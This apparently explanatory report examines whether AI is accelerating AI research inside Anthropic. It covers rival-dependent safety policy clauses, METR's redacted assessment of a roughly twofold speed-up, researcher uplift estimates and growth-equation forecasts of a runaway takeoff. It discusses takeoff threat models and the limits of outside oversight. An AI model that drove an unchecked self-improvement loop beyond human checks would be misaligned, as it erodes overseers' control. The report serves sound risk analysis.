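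Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications of the declaration. Its policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If only future models cross it, Anthropic might argue that its current models don't trigger the review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had already promised new security measures and a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports.

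### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier policy made a stronger promise, to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

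Anthropic's current policy has several provisions about rivals, including a marginal-risk clause. The clause applies when Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and defends going ahead partly because other companies' systems pose much of that risk anyway. Anthropic must then publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and governments. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also commits to saying when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' systems.

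The policy also includes a commitment for when Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model over the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is the closest the policy comes to slowing a local takeoff. But Anthropic has to know what its rivals have, and rivals hide their best models. A company could be six months ahead, suspect as much, and still lack clear evidence. The commitment also doesn't apply if several companies are within weeks of one another, however fast they are all moving. Other commitments in the policy aim to keep Anthropic in line with its industry-wide recommendations, but only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing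 the same.

OpenAI also has a marginal-risk clause, which lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing the requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them and remain more protective than the rival. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), a news story, linked this policy change to competitive pressure.

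That last condition rules out a spiral in which two companies take turns undercutting each other, as long as both obey it, but the least careful developer could still set the standard for everyone else. If nine companies have strong safeguards and a tenth has almost none, all nine could weaken theirs to just above the tenth's level, provided each judged that its own change made little difference.

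The case for these clauses is strongest for released models. If anyone can download a system that helps to make a dangerous pathogen, a second company's strict controls on an equally capable model protect people less. The case is much weaker for acceleration inside a company, where a second research loop usually adds to the field's risk. The rival model that a company has to check may also never be released.

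Critics mostly object that the clauses give each company an excuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the change as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else did so first. He argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. He also doubts that the rest of the policy binds Anthropic to much, since the company can rewrite it at any time, and sees it as a plan outsiders must take on trust. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher, had left partly over the policy changes.

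Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that a promise the company was going to break was worth little, and that it was better to say so in advance. Mowshowitz himself gives it credit for that. But the excuse problem remains even if everyone is honest. Two companies might each be willing to adopt strict safeguards if they were 90% sure the other was doing the same. If each is only 60% sure, neither will, although both would have been happy to. Better promises wouldn't help them much, because they would still have no way to check on each other. This is why Anthropic's policy says it will invest in safety demonstrations that outsiders can follow, and why it would ultimately prefer third parties to judge every leading developer.

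### Criteria for any project

The companies' thresholds can't be used to rank projects, but they suggest looking mainly at how much of the research AI is doing and whether progress has become faster as a result. Either measure can mislead without the other. If AI does half of a project's research but progress has sped up by only a tenth, something else is holding the project back, perhaps a shortage of chips for experiments. If the pace of progress has doubled while AI does only a twentieth of the research, the cause is more likely to be hiring, extra computing power or a single good idea.

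Anthropic has published the most detailed scale for the share of research done by AI. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task fully autonomously. At AL4, the level that the 26% figure for August refers to, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Other companies could publish the same measurement, but Business Today notes that there is no standard method and that companies may use AI to grade work done by AI.

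Secrecy affects every other criterion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three internal models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October. Anyone who judged the company by its public models would have missed them. METR could look further because Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by pointing to a real drawback of openness, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

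These criteria suit projects whose takeoff would come from AI R&D automation. A small team on the path that Byrnes describes would score low on nearly all of them until its new algorithm worked, because it would have few chips, little automation and no earlier rate of progress worth measuring. For a large company, they could look like this:

| Criterion | What to record | What points to higher stand-alone risk | How it can mislead |
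|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research automated | Share of R&D work that AI completes from a high-level prompt, by type of work | The share is rising quickly and includes choosing what to try next, as well as coding | The automated work may be the easy part, and the unautomated part may set the pace |
| Speed-up | Progress per year, including unreleased models, divided by the rate in a fixed period before AI helped much | At least double, with a range of error that stays well above 1, and AI as the main cause | A bigger training run or a late start can look like acceleration |
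| Experiment compute | Chips available for experiments and for running AI researchers, after serving customers | Enough to test many more ideas than human staff could produce | Total chip purchases say little about how many go to research |
| Bottlenecks | The likeliest limit over the next year: chips, data, new ideas or human review | Output keeps rising as AI labour grows, with no sign of queues for chips or reviewers | A limit may appear only after the current one has gone |
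| Secrecy | The gap between the best internal and best released models, and what outside assessors can see and publish | A growing gap, with few outsiders able to check the company's figures | Start-ups and companies with ordinary trade secrets also hide their work |

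## How much has AI sped up development inside one company?

Anthropic is the only company whose speed-up an outside group has examined with extensive access to internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of development in October 2026 was twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and it credits most of the increase to AI. How relevant this is to Anthropic's own takeoff risk depends on how METR measured the speed-up, what caused it, and whether other companies sped up too.

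### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

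Besides scores for unreleased models, METR had data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over the years, its headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances. It also had counts of code, staff surveys by team, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. The 15 or so interviews covered a wide set of topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Mowshowitz reports that in a few cases Anthropic also withheld data it considered too sensitive to share.

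METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, and METR accepts that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and its team still disagrees about it. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in a speed-up of about two times, with wide uncertainty. They had initially thought any marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on chips. Their change of mind suggests that the redacted evidence was fairly strong, but outsiders cannot check how strong.

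Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the published version "is missing too much". It also reports a worry that METR can't act as a check on Anthropic while its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. That dependence could make METR lenient, but its conclusion was less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own public account. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's August risk report put the central estimate of the speedup just below two and said it was plausible that the company exceeded two overall. The public version left out that possibility, which METR was able to disclose. The incomplete evidence is a more serious problem, since Anthropic decided which parts of METR's argument others could examine.

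### From benchmark scores to a speed-up

The main unredacted evidence is a calculation from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI created the original index to combine many benchmarks into a single score for each model.

Averaging the raw scores wouldn't work, because hardly any two models have taken all the same tests. The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In a common version of the method, the chance that model $m$ solves task $j$ is

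$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the task's difficulty, and $a_j$ describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. A model that has taken only ten tests still gets an ability score, as long as enough other models have taken those tests too. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

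An analyst can estimate the speed-up by plotting a company's model scores over time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a bend. The speed-up is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. METR put the bend at October 2025 and found a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its graph shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15.

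METR describes this as roughly two years of past progress in one year. That assumes a point means the same amount of progress at every level, which the formula doesn't guarantee. The best argument for this assumption is that scores had risen fairly steadily before, so it is reasonable to treat 15 points as a normal year for Anthropic. But the index mostly contains tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR restricts its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed, so the argument applies to Anthropic only by analogy. A constant overstatement wouldn't affect the estimated speed-up, because it would cancel out when one slope is divided by the other. The estimate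 would be too high if the gap between benchmarks and real work were widening, as Naam thinks it is.

The measured speedup also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index, across all companies, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Nearly all of METR's baseline falls after that change, so today's progress would look even faster compared with the field's pace in 2022 and 2023. The 2024 jump also shows that the rate of progress can almost double without AI doing much of the research, so a doubling alone doesn't show that a self-improvement loop has begun.

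Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. A single jump and a lasting speedup lead to different forecasts. If a company that normally gains 15 points a year also makes a one-off jump of 12, it gains 27 points that year, 1.8 times the usual amount, and 15 the year after.

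He replies that the claim of a jump no longer holds once the graph includes the unreleased models. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it added newer internal models. These are the most recent models, so they are the best evidence on whether the faster pace continued after Mythos.

There are also few internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's graph in several ways and found that the data fit a jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored within 1.7 points of them, equivalent to about three weeks of progress. If these are versions of the same underlying models, as dprkay suspects, the two internal models add less independent evidence than their separate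 points on the graph suggest. METR's argument that a jump alone doesn't explain the data still holds, but some of the 1.9 figure could come from the jump.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analysis methods. This is wider than the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty within one method. A factor of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR settled on about two after considering everything it had seen, including the redacted material, so a reader who has only the public index has less reason to be confident in that figure than METR does.

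METR also says its overall figure might be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It says the figure might be too low because some growth rates appear to have risen further recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much the models' practical effects grew.

### Does the acceleration belong to Anthropic or to the field?

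When METR included models from all developers in an alternative analysis, its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the gap. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case adding the others' scores could hide some real acceleration at Anthropic.

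The 1.4 figure comes from pooled data that still include Anthropic, so it does not measure the speed-up of everyone else. Both 1.9 and 1.4 can be correct. Suppose that before October 2025 the best models from all companies gained 15 points a year, while Anthropic's own gained 11 because it was falling behind. Suppose both now gain 21 because Anthropic has caught up and its models are the best. Anthropic's speed-up is then 21 divided by 11, or 1.9, and the pooled speed-up is 21 divided by 15, or 1.4. (These slopes are invented to match the two ratios, and the ones in METR's graph are steeper.) In this example, part of Anthropic's acceleration comes from catching up with its rivals, whose past work may have made that easier.

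The pooled figure also can't show whether the other companies have sped up. The best score overall could rise 1.4 times as fast because every company is going faster, in which case the causes are probably shared and Anthropic's stand-alone risk is a good guide to the other companies' risk. It could also rise that fast because only Anthropic has sped up a lot and now sets the record, which would make a local takeoff more plausible.

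Revenue shows how an aggregate can mislead in this way. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total grew faster because Anthropic had become a larger part of it, which could happen without either company speeding up.

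There are two further reasons not to rely heavily on the 1.4 figure. First, the links between Anthropic's internal benchmarks and Epoch's public data are sparse, and according to the explainer on the index, scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Comparisons between companies depend on those links much more than comparisons among Anthropic's own models do. Second, METR had unreleased models from Anthropic but not from Anthropic's rivals. If OpenAI or Google also had much stronger unreleased models, as seems likely, the pooled trend is too low for recent dates and the field's speed-up is larger than 1.4.

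The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 is a reason to doubt that all of the acceleration is particular to Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much is. Finding that out would require the same calculation for each of the other companies, including their unreleased models.

### Why faster researchers don't make an equally fast company

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

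METR's doubts about self-reports go back to a controlled trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers, who thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with AI tools explains part of that result, and today's tools are far better. Repeating the trial would settle how much AI helps now, but programmers no longer want to work without it. METR (2026) quotes a participant in a follow-up study who avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, for fear of having to do them by hand. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the measured benefit too low, so the best available method for measuring uplift is now unreliable, at a time when the uplift is large.

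Greenblatt had raised a more basic objection in the spring, when Anthropic published a survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he complained that nobody outside the company knew what question staff had been asked. "Four times as productive" could mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because people in large teams slow one another down. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This figure can be large while the benefit is modest, because people do many small jobs with AI that they would never have done by hand.

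Greenblatt prefers the first definition, which he calls serial labour acceleration. He guessed that the true value at Anthropic was about 1.55, and thought that well-informed staff would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He said that if he came to believe the value was 4, he would expect AI research to be automated far sooner.

A METR researcher, Thomas Kwa, tried in July 2026 to estimate the same quantity without asking anyone how productive they felt. Anthropic had reported in *When AI builds itself* that the amount of code its engineers merged per day had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the old level. Kwa assumes that coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and that AI doesn't help with the other half at all. If code output rises by a factor $M$ and coding has a share $\beta$ of the work, the researcher's uplift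 in the simplest model is

$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx 2.83$$

This model assumes that code and other work can replace each other to a moderate degree. Kwa shows that the estimated uplift hardly depends on this, and stays between about 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code were a poor substitute for thinking, eight times as much code would help less. But researchers would also move their time away from coding, so they could have produced that much code only if AI had made each hour of coding 20 or more times as productive. That would have freed up many hours for everything else.

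The result depends much more on how valuable the code is. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less on the most important code, the uplift falls to around 2. Some of the extra code also does little for research, such as a web page for watching an experiment that someone would previously have checked by hand. But even a 1.3-fold gain on work other than coding would raise the estimate to 3.2. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis.

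An uplift of 2.5 or 2.8 for researchers is worth less than that to the company, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Greenblatt's rough formula, which Kwa also uses, is

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is the effective speed of the research staff and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If $L$ rises 2.83-fold and $C$ stays on its old path, software progress becomes 1.77 times as fast. Greenblatt puts software at about two-thirds of overall progress and larger training runs at the rest. That remaining third continues at its old pace, so the speed-up for the whole company is $\tfrac23\times1.77+\tfrac13$, or about 1.5. The fourfold gain in the Mythos survey, taken at face value, would give about 1.75, and a doubling would need an uplift of around 5.3.

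Anthropic had reached a very different conclusion in the spring. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which implies an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt found this hard to believe and asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning. METR's finding makes the estimate look even less plausible, because progress has apparently doubled since then and even the Slack polls put the uplift at no more than 12.

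Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour must have sped up for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. In Cotra's calculation, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiment chips matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup must keep growing to hold the new pace. After some months of this, Cotra thinks it might be about 10 times, and notes that this is close to the 12 that staff report.

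That agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra's figure of 10 depends on the estimate that progress has doubled and on the assumption that Anthropic's supply of experiment chips has only followed its earlier trend. If Anthropic has given its researchers many more chips than that trend implies, a much smaller uplift would be enough to explain the doubling.

### How much of the credit belongs to AI

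METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would now be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the chips used to train the models themselves. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI are among the redactions.

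Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that ruling out training compute as a cause doesn't rule out R&D compute, the chips researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to work out how a company should respond if AI made its researchers three times as productive. They would have three times as many ideas to test, so each extra chip would be worth more, and under the formula the company's best response is to triple their chips too. Software progress would then also triple, because the formula's exponents add up to one, with labour contributing 55% of the gain and chips 45%. If this split applies to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, then AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and extra R&D compute for 36%. The remaining 20% has other causes.

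Some of METR's interviews support this. One staff member described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked, and another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". But the calculation shows what Anthropic ought to have done, and nobody outside the company knows what it did. The calculation also assumes that extra chips cost no more than earlier ones. Their cost probably rises, because Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from customers and from training. Tadepalli accepts this but calculates that for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of the next chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the number of chips doubled, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment despite having a year and strong reasons to make it. AI's share would also be larger if labour mattered much more than compute, but Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates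 that leading companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute.

The disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If AI had never improved, Anthropic would have had little reason to move so many chips into experiments, so AI is the original cause of both effects, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli's 44% is the part that AI would have produced if the chips had stayed where they were. That number is more useful for someone considering limits on R&D compute, and Tadepalli concludes that such limits would work better than METR's figure suggests. For example, if researchers became 2.5 times as productive, software progress would be 2.5 times as fast if the number of chips grew in proportion, but only about 1.7 times as fast if it stayed the same.

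The two assumptions about chips also lead to very different interpretations of the evidence on uplift. The speed-ups below use Greenblatt's formula and his two-thirds share for software, and leave out the extra difficulty of finding new ideas.

| Researcher uplift | Where the figure comes from | Company speed-up if experiment chips stay on their old path | Company speed-up if experiment chips rise in proportion |
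|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate, second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | Staff survey, March 2026 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | Slack polls, October 2026 | 2.9 | 8.3 |

METR's doubling is consistent with an uplift of 2.5 and plenty of extra chips, or an uplift of more than 5 and no extra chips. It isn't consistent with an uplift of 12 and a proportional increase in chips, which would have made Anthropic's progress about eight times as fast. Either the staff are greatly overestimating their gains, or Anthropic couldn't supply the chips that such gains would justify. The first explanation seems more likely because people have badly misjudged their own speed before, though both could be partly true. Kwa's figure predates the models that staff were using in October, so the real uplift by then was probably above 2.5.

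Anthropic could narrow this down without revealing any research secrets. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing power and how much of their R&D is done by AI. Allocation figures going back to early 2025 would show whether computing power for experiments has grown as fast as Tadepalli expects.

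METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the likely limits changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Tadepalli thinks the finding about experiment compute is true only because Anthropic can keep adding chips. If so, the speed-up would be expensive to sustain and would favor whichever company could buy the most chips.

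METR sees a significant risk that further progress will speed up development even more. People at Anthropic told METR that AI currently speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with only some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. Chan and colleagues' growth equation starts from full automation, which Anthropic hasn't reached. A company could stay at twice its old pace for years if each gain from AI only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

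The published estimates can't yet show whether the speed-up is increasing. Within about six weeks, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, the Haiku 5.5 documentation gave 1.7, and METR gave 1.9. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the same trend, so the higher estimates may reflect a change that had already happened rather than rapid acceleration during those weeks. Measuring several more models in the same way over the next year would provide much better evidence.

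## How is the chance of takeoff within a set period estimated?

METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice its old pace as of October 2026, but this doesn't imply a date for a takeoff. To get a probability from the estimate, a forecaster has to define a takeoff, set a deadline, and make an assumption about how the pace will change. Most of the disagreement over dates is about that last assumption.

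### From a speed-up to a probability

Suppose the event is that Company A's speed-up reaches 10, and the window is the next 24 months. A forecaster can describe the risk with a hazard rate, $h(t)$, which is the chance per month that the event happens at time $t$ if it hasn't happened already. The probability that it happens within $T$ months is then

$$p = 1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

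A constant hazard of 1% a month gives a 21% chance of takeoff over two years. This is slightly less than 1% multiplied by 24 months, because takeoff can happen in a later month only if it hasn't happened already. If the hazard instead starts at 0.5% a month and doubles every six months, the probability is 12% after one year and 48% after two. Multiplying the initial 0.5% by 24 months would give only 12% for the two years.

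The hazard also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods can support a takeoff, and that if they can, the hazard is 5% a month. The chance of a takeoff in the next year is then 23%. If no takeoff happens that year, the chance that the methods can support one falls from 50% to 35%, and the chance of a takeoff in the following year falls to 16%, even though nobody has made the company safer.

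The simplest way to use a measured speed-up is to extrapolate it. A speed-up of 1 means no acceleration, so it makes sense to extrapolate only the part above 1. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) does this for AI's uplift to programmers, estimating how quickly "uplift minus one" doubles. The table applies the method to a whole company, showing how many months the company would take to reach ten times its old pace, starting from METR's central estimate or either end of its range.

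| The part above 1 doubles every | Starting from 1.3 | Starting from 2 | Starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| 12 months | 59 months | 38 months | 26 months |
| 24 months | 118 months | 76 months | 52 months |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to six-month doubling, 25% to twelve-month doubling and 50% to something slower, including a stall. The forecaster also gives a 50% chance that the true speed-up today is 2, and 25% each to 1.3 and 3. The chance of reaching ten times the old pace is then 19% within 24 months and 31% within 30 months. The second figure is higher because two more of the table's cases fall within 30 months.

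METR's measurement supplies the columns of this table but not the rows, because one measurement of the speed-up can't show how fast it is growing. Estimating the rows requires either several more years of data or a theory of the feedback loop.

### The date a feedback model gives

The usual theory is the growth equation from Chan, Winter and colleagues, in which $\lambda$ measures how much extra research labour helps and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, the outcome depends on the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$. If $r$ is above 1, growth keeps speeding up until the equation reaches infinity on a definite date, here called the runaway point.

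The meaning of $r$ varies between papers. Ord uses it for $1+\lambda-\beta$ instead of the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, though both have a threshold at 1. For $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$, the ratio is 1.386 and Ord's value is 1.39, but they are this close only because $\beta$ is close to 1. With $\lambda=0.7$ and $\beta=0.5$, the ratio is 1.4 and Ord's value is 1.2.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use the equation to work out when the runaway point comes. If $g$ is today's growth rate per month, the time left is

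$$T^*=\frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,g}$$

A doubling time of 4.5 months means $g=\ln 2/4.5=0.154$, so the time to the runaway point is $T^*=1/(0.39\times0.154)$, or 16.65 months. The formula holds at every moment, so when growth is ten times as fast as today, a tenth of the original 16.65 months remains. Growth therefore reaches ten times today's pace after about 15 months. Nobody in this literature expects anything to become infinite, and Ord takes the runaway point as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then.

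The phrase "a 4.5-month doubling time" is ambiguous. In the calculation above, it describes the growth rate at the start. Because growth then speeds up, the first doubling takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling itself takes 4.5 months, the runaway point moves to 19 months.

### Small steps and large ones

The 16.65-month figure comes from treating progress as a smooth stream of tiny improvements. Li and colleagues instead model progress as separate steps that arrive at random times. Each step multiplies software quality by the same factor, and the average wait for the next step shrinks as quality rises. The starting growth rate is the same in every row below.

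| Size of each improvement | Average time to the runaway point | Range covering the middle 90% | Chance of reaching it within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| A doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14.0% |
| A tenfold gain | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 19.6% |

When progress comes in 1% steps, short and long waits average out, and the takeoff date is nearly certain. With tenfold steps, the first takes about 15 months on average, and most of the uncertainty is about that wait. If it comes in month two, the rest follow quickly. Large steps therefore make the average takeoff date later but an early takeoff more likely, so a single median date is a poor summary of the risk over a short window.

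Li and colleagues call these numbers illustrations of their theorems, not forecasts of AI development, and say that nothing in the real world directly measures the size of a step. The 14–20% range also assumes that AI already does all the research, that $r$ is known exactly, and that chips and data never run short. No company meets the first condition yet. With doubling-sized steps, the chance of reaching the runaway point within 24 months is about 79%, but it falls to 14% for a company that fully automates its research a year from now, because only 12 of those months remain.

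If the model uses doubling-sized steps, the time left before the runaway point averages 4.2 times the current doubling time, with a 5% chance that it is less than about 2.1 times. Someone who needs twelve months to prepare and wants to be 95% sure of finishing has to start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The relative uncertainty doesn't shrink as the runaway point approaches, so waiting for a better estimate helps less than one would expect.

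### What happens when r is close to 1

The date is extremely sensitive to $r$, because the time left is inversely proportional to how far $r$ is above 1. Keeping $\beta$ at 1.01 and the doubling time at 4.5 months, and assuming smooth progress, the runaway point comes after:

| $r$ | Time to the runaway point |
|---|---|
| 2.09 | 6 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.20 | 32 months |
| 1.10 | 5.4 years |
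| 1.05 | 10.7 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1 or less | Never |

One published estimate of $r$ has a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09, which covers the whole table. Li and colleagues fit a bell-shaped curve to the logarithm of $r$ from that range, which gives a 74% chance that $r$ is above 1. If $r$ is above 1, the median time to the runaway point is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average time is infinite because values of $r$ just above 1 give extremely long waits.

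Assuming smooth progress after complete automation, the same curve gives a 25% chance of reaching the runaway point within one year, 22% in the second year, 17% in the three years after that, 11% later still, and 26% never (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding). When $r$ was fixed at 1.386, the chance within one year was zero. Almost all of the near-term risk in this calculation comes from not knowing $r$, so a better estimate of $r$ could raise or lower the probability substantially. Li and colleagues warn that the curve is also illustrative.

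### Acceleration without a runaway

A takeoff may also have no runaway point. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay before each improvement can speed up research. They find, as Ord did for a fixed generation time, that growth gets very fast but never infinite, however short the delay. With a three-month delay and $r=1.386$, the number of doublings per month itself doubles about every 6.4 months once the process settles down, so progress would become ten times as fast every 21 months.

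Ord's example of a loop without such a limit is an early model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs that do research run on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. This requires the time per round to get arbitrarily close to zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. Forethought argues that training and experiments could keep getting shorter, because better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. Both can be right over the next few years, because today's training times may be far above the shortest possible ones. Forecasts should therefore estimate the chance of reaching a given pace of progress, such as ten times the old one, since the chance of literally infinite growth is close to zero even if the danger is high.

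Recognising the early part of such a curve is hard. Li and colleagues imagine an observer with every advantage, including a complete record of improvements and their dates, and ask how many improvements the observer needs to distinguish accelerating growth from steady growth with a 5% error rate. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs 130, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves ten months. If each is a doubling, the observer needs nine, which takes 17.3 months and leaves less than two.

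In practice, observers have only benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests which kinds of curve best predict scores they weren't fitted to. Three of its four measures of capability show strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models. Two straight lines, one before a break and one after it, fit those three measures best. A single improvement in methods would produce this pattern, whereas a feedback loop should eventually make the line keep bending upwards. But two straight lines can fit the early part of a bending curve quite well, so this evidence doesn't rule out a loop.

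### What forecasters have been asked

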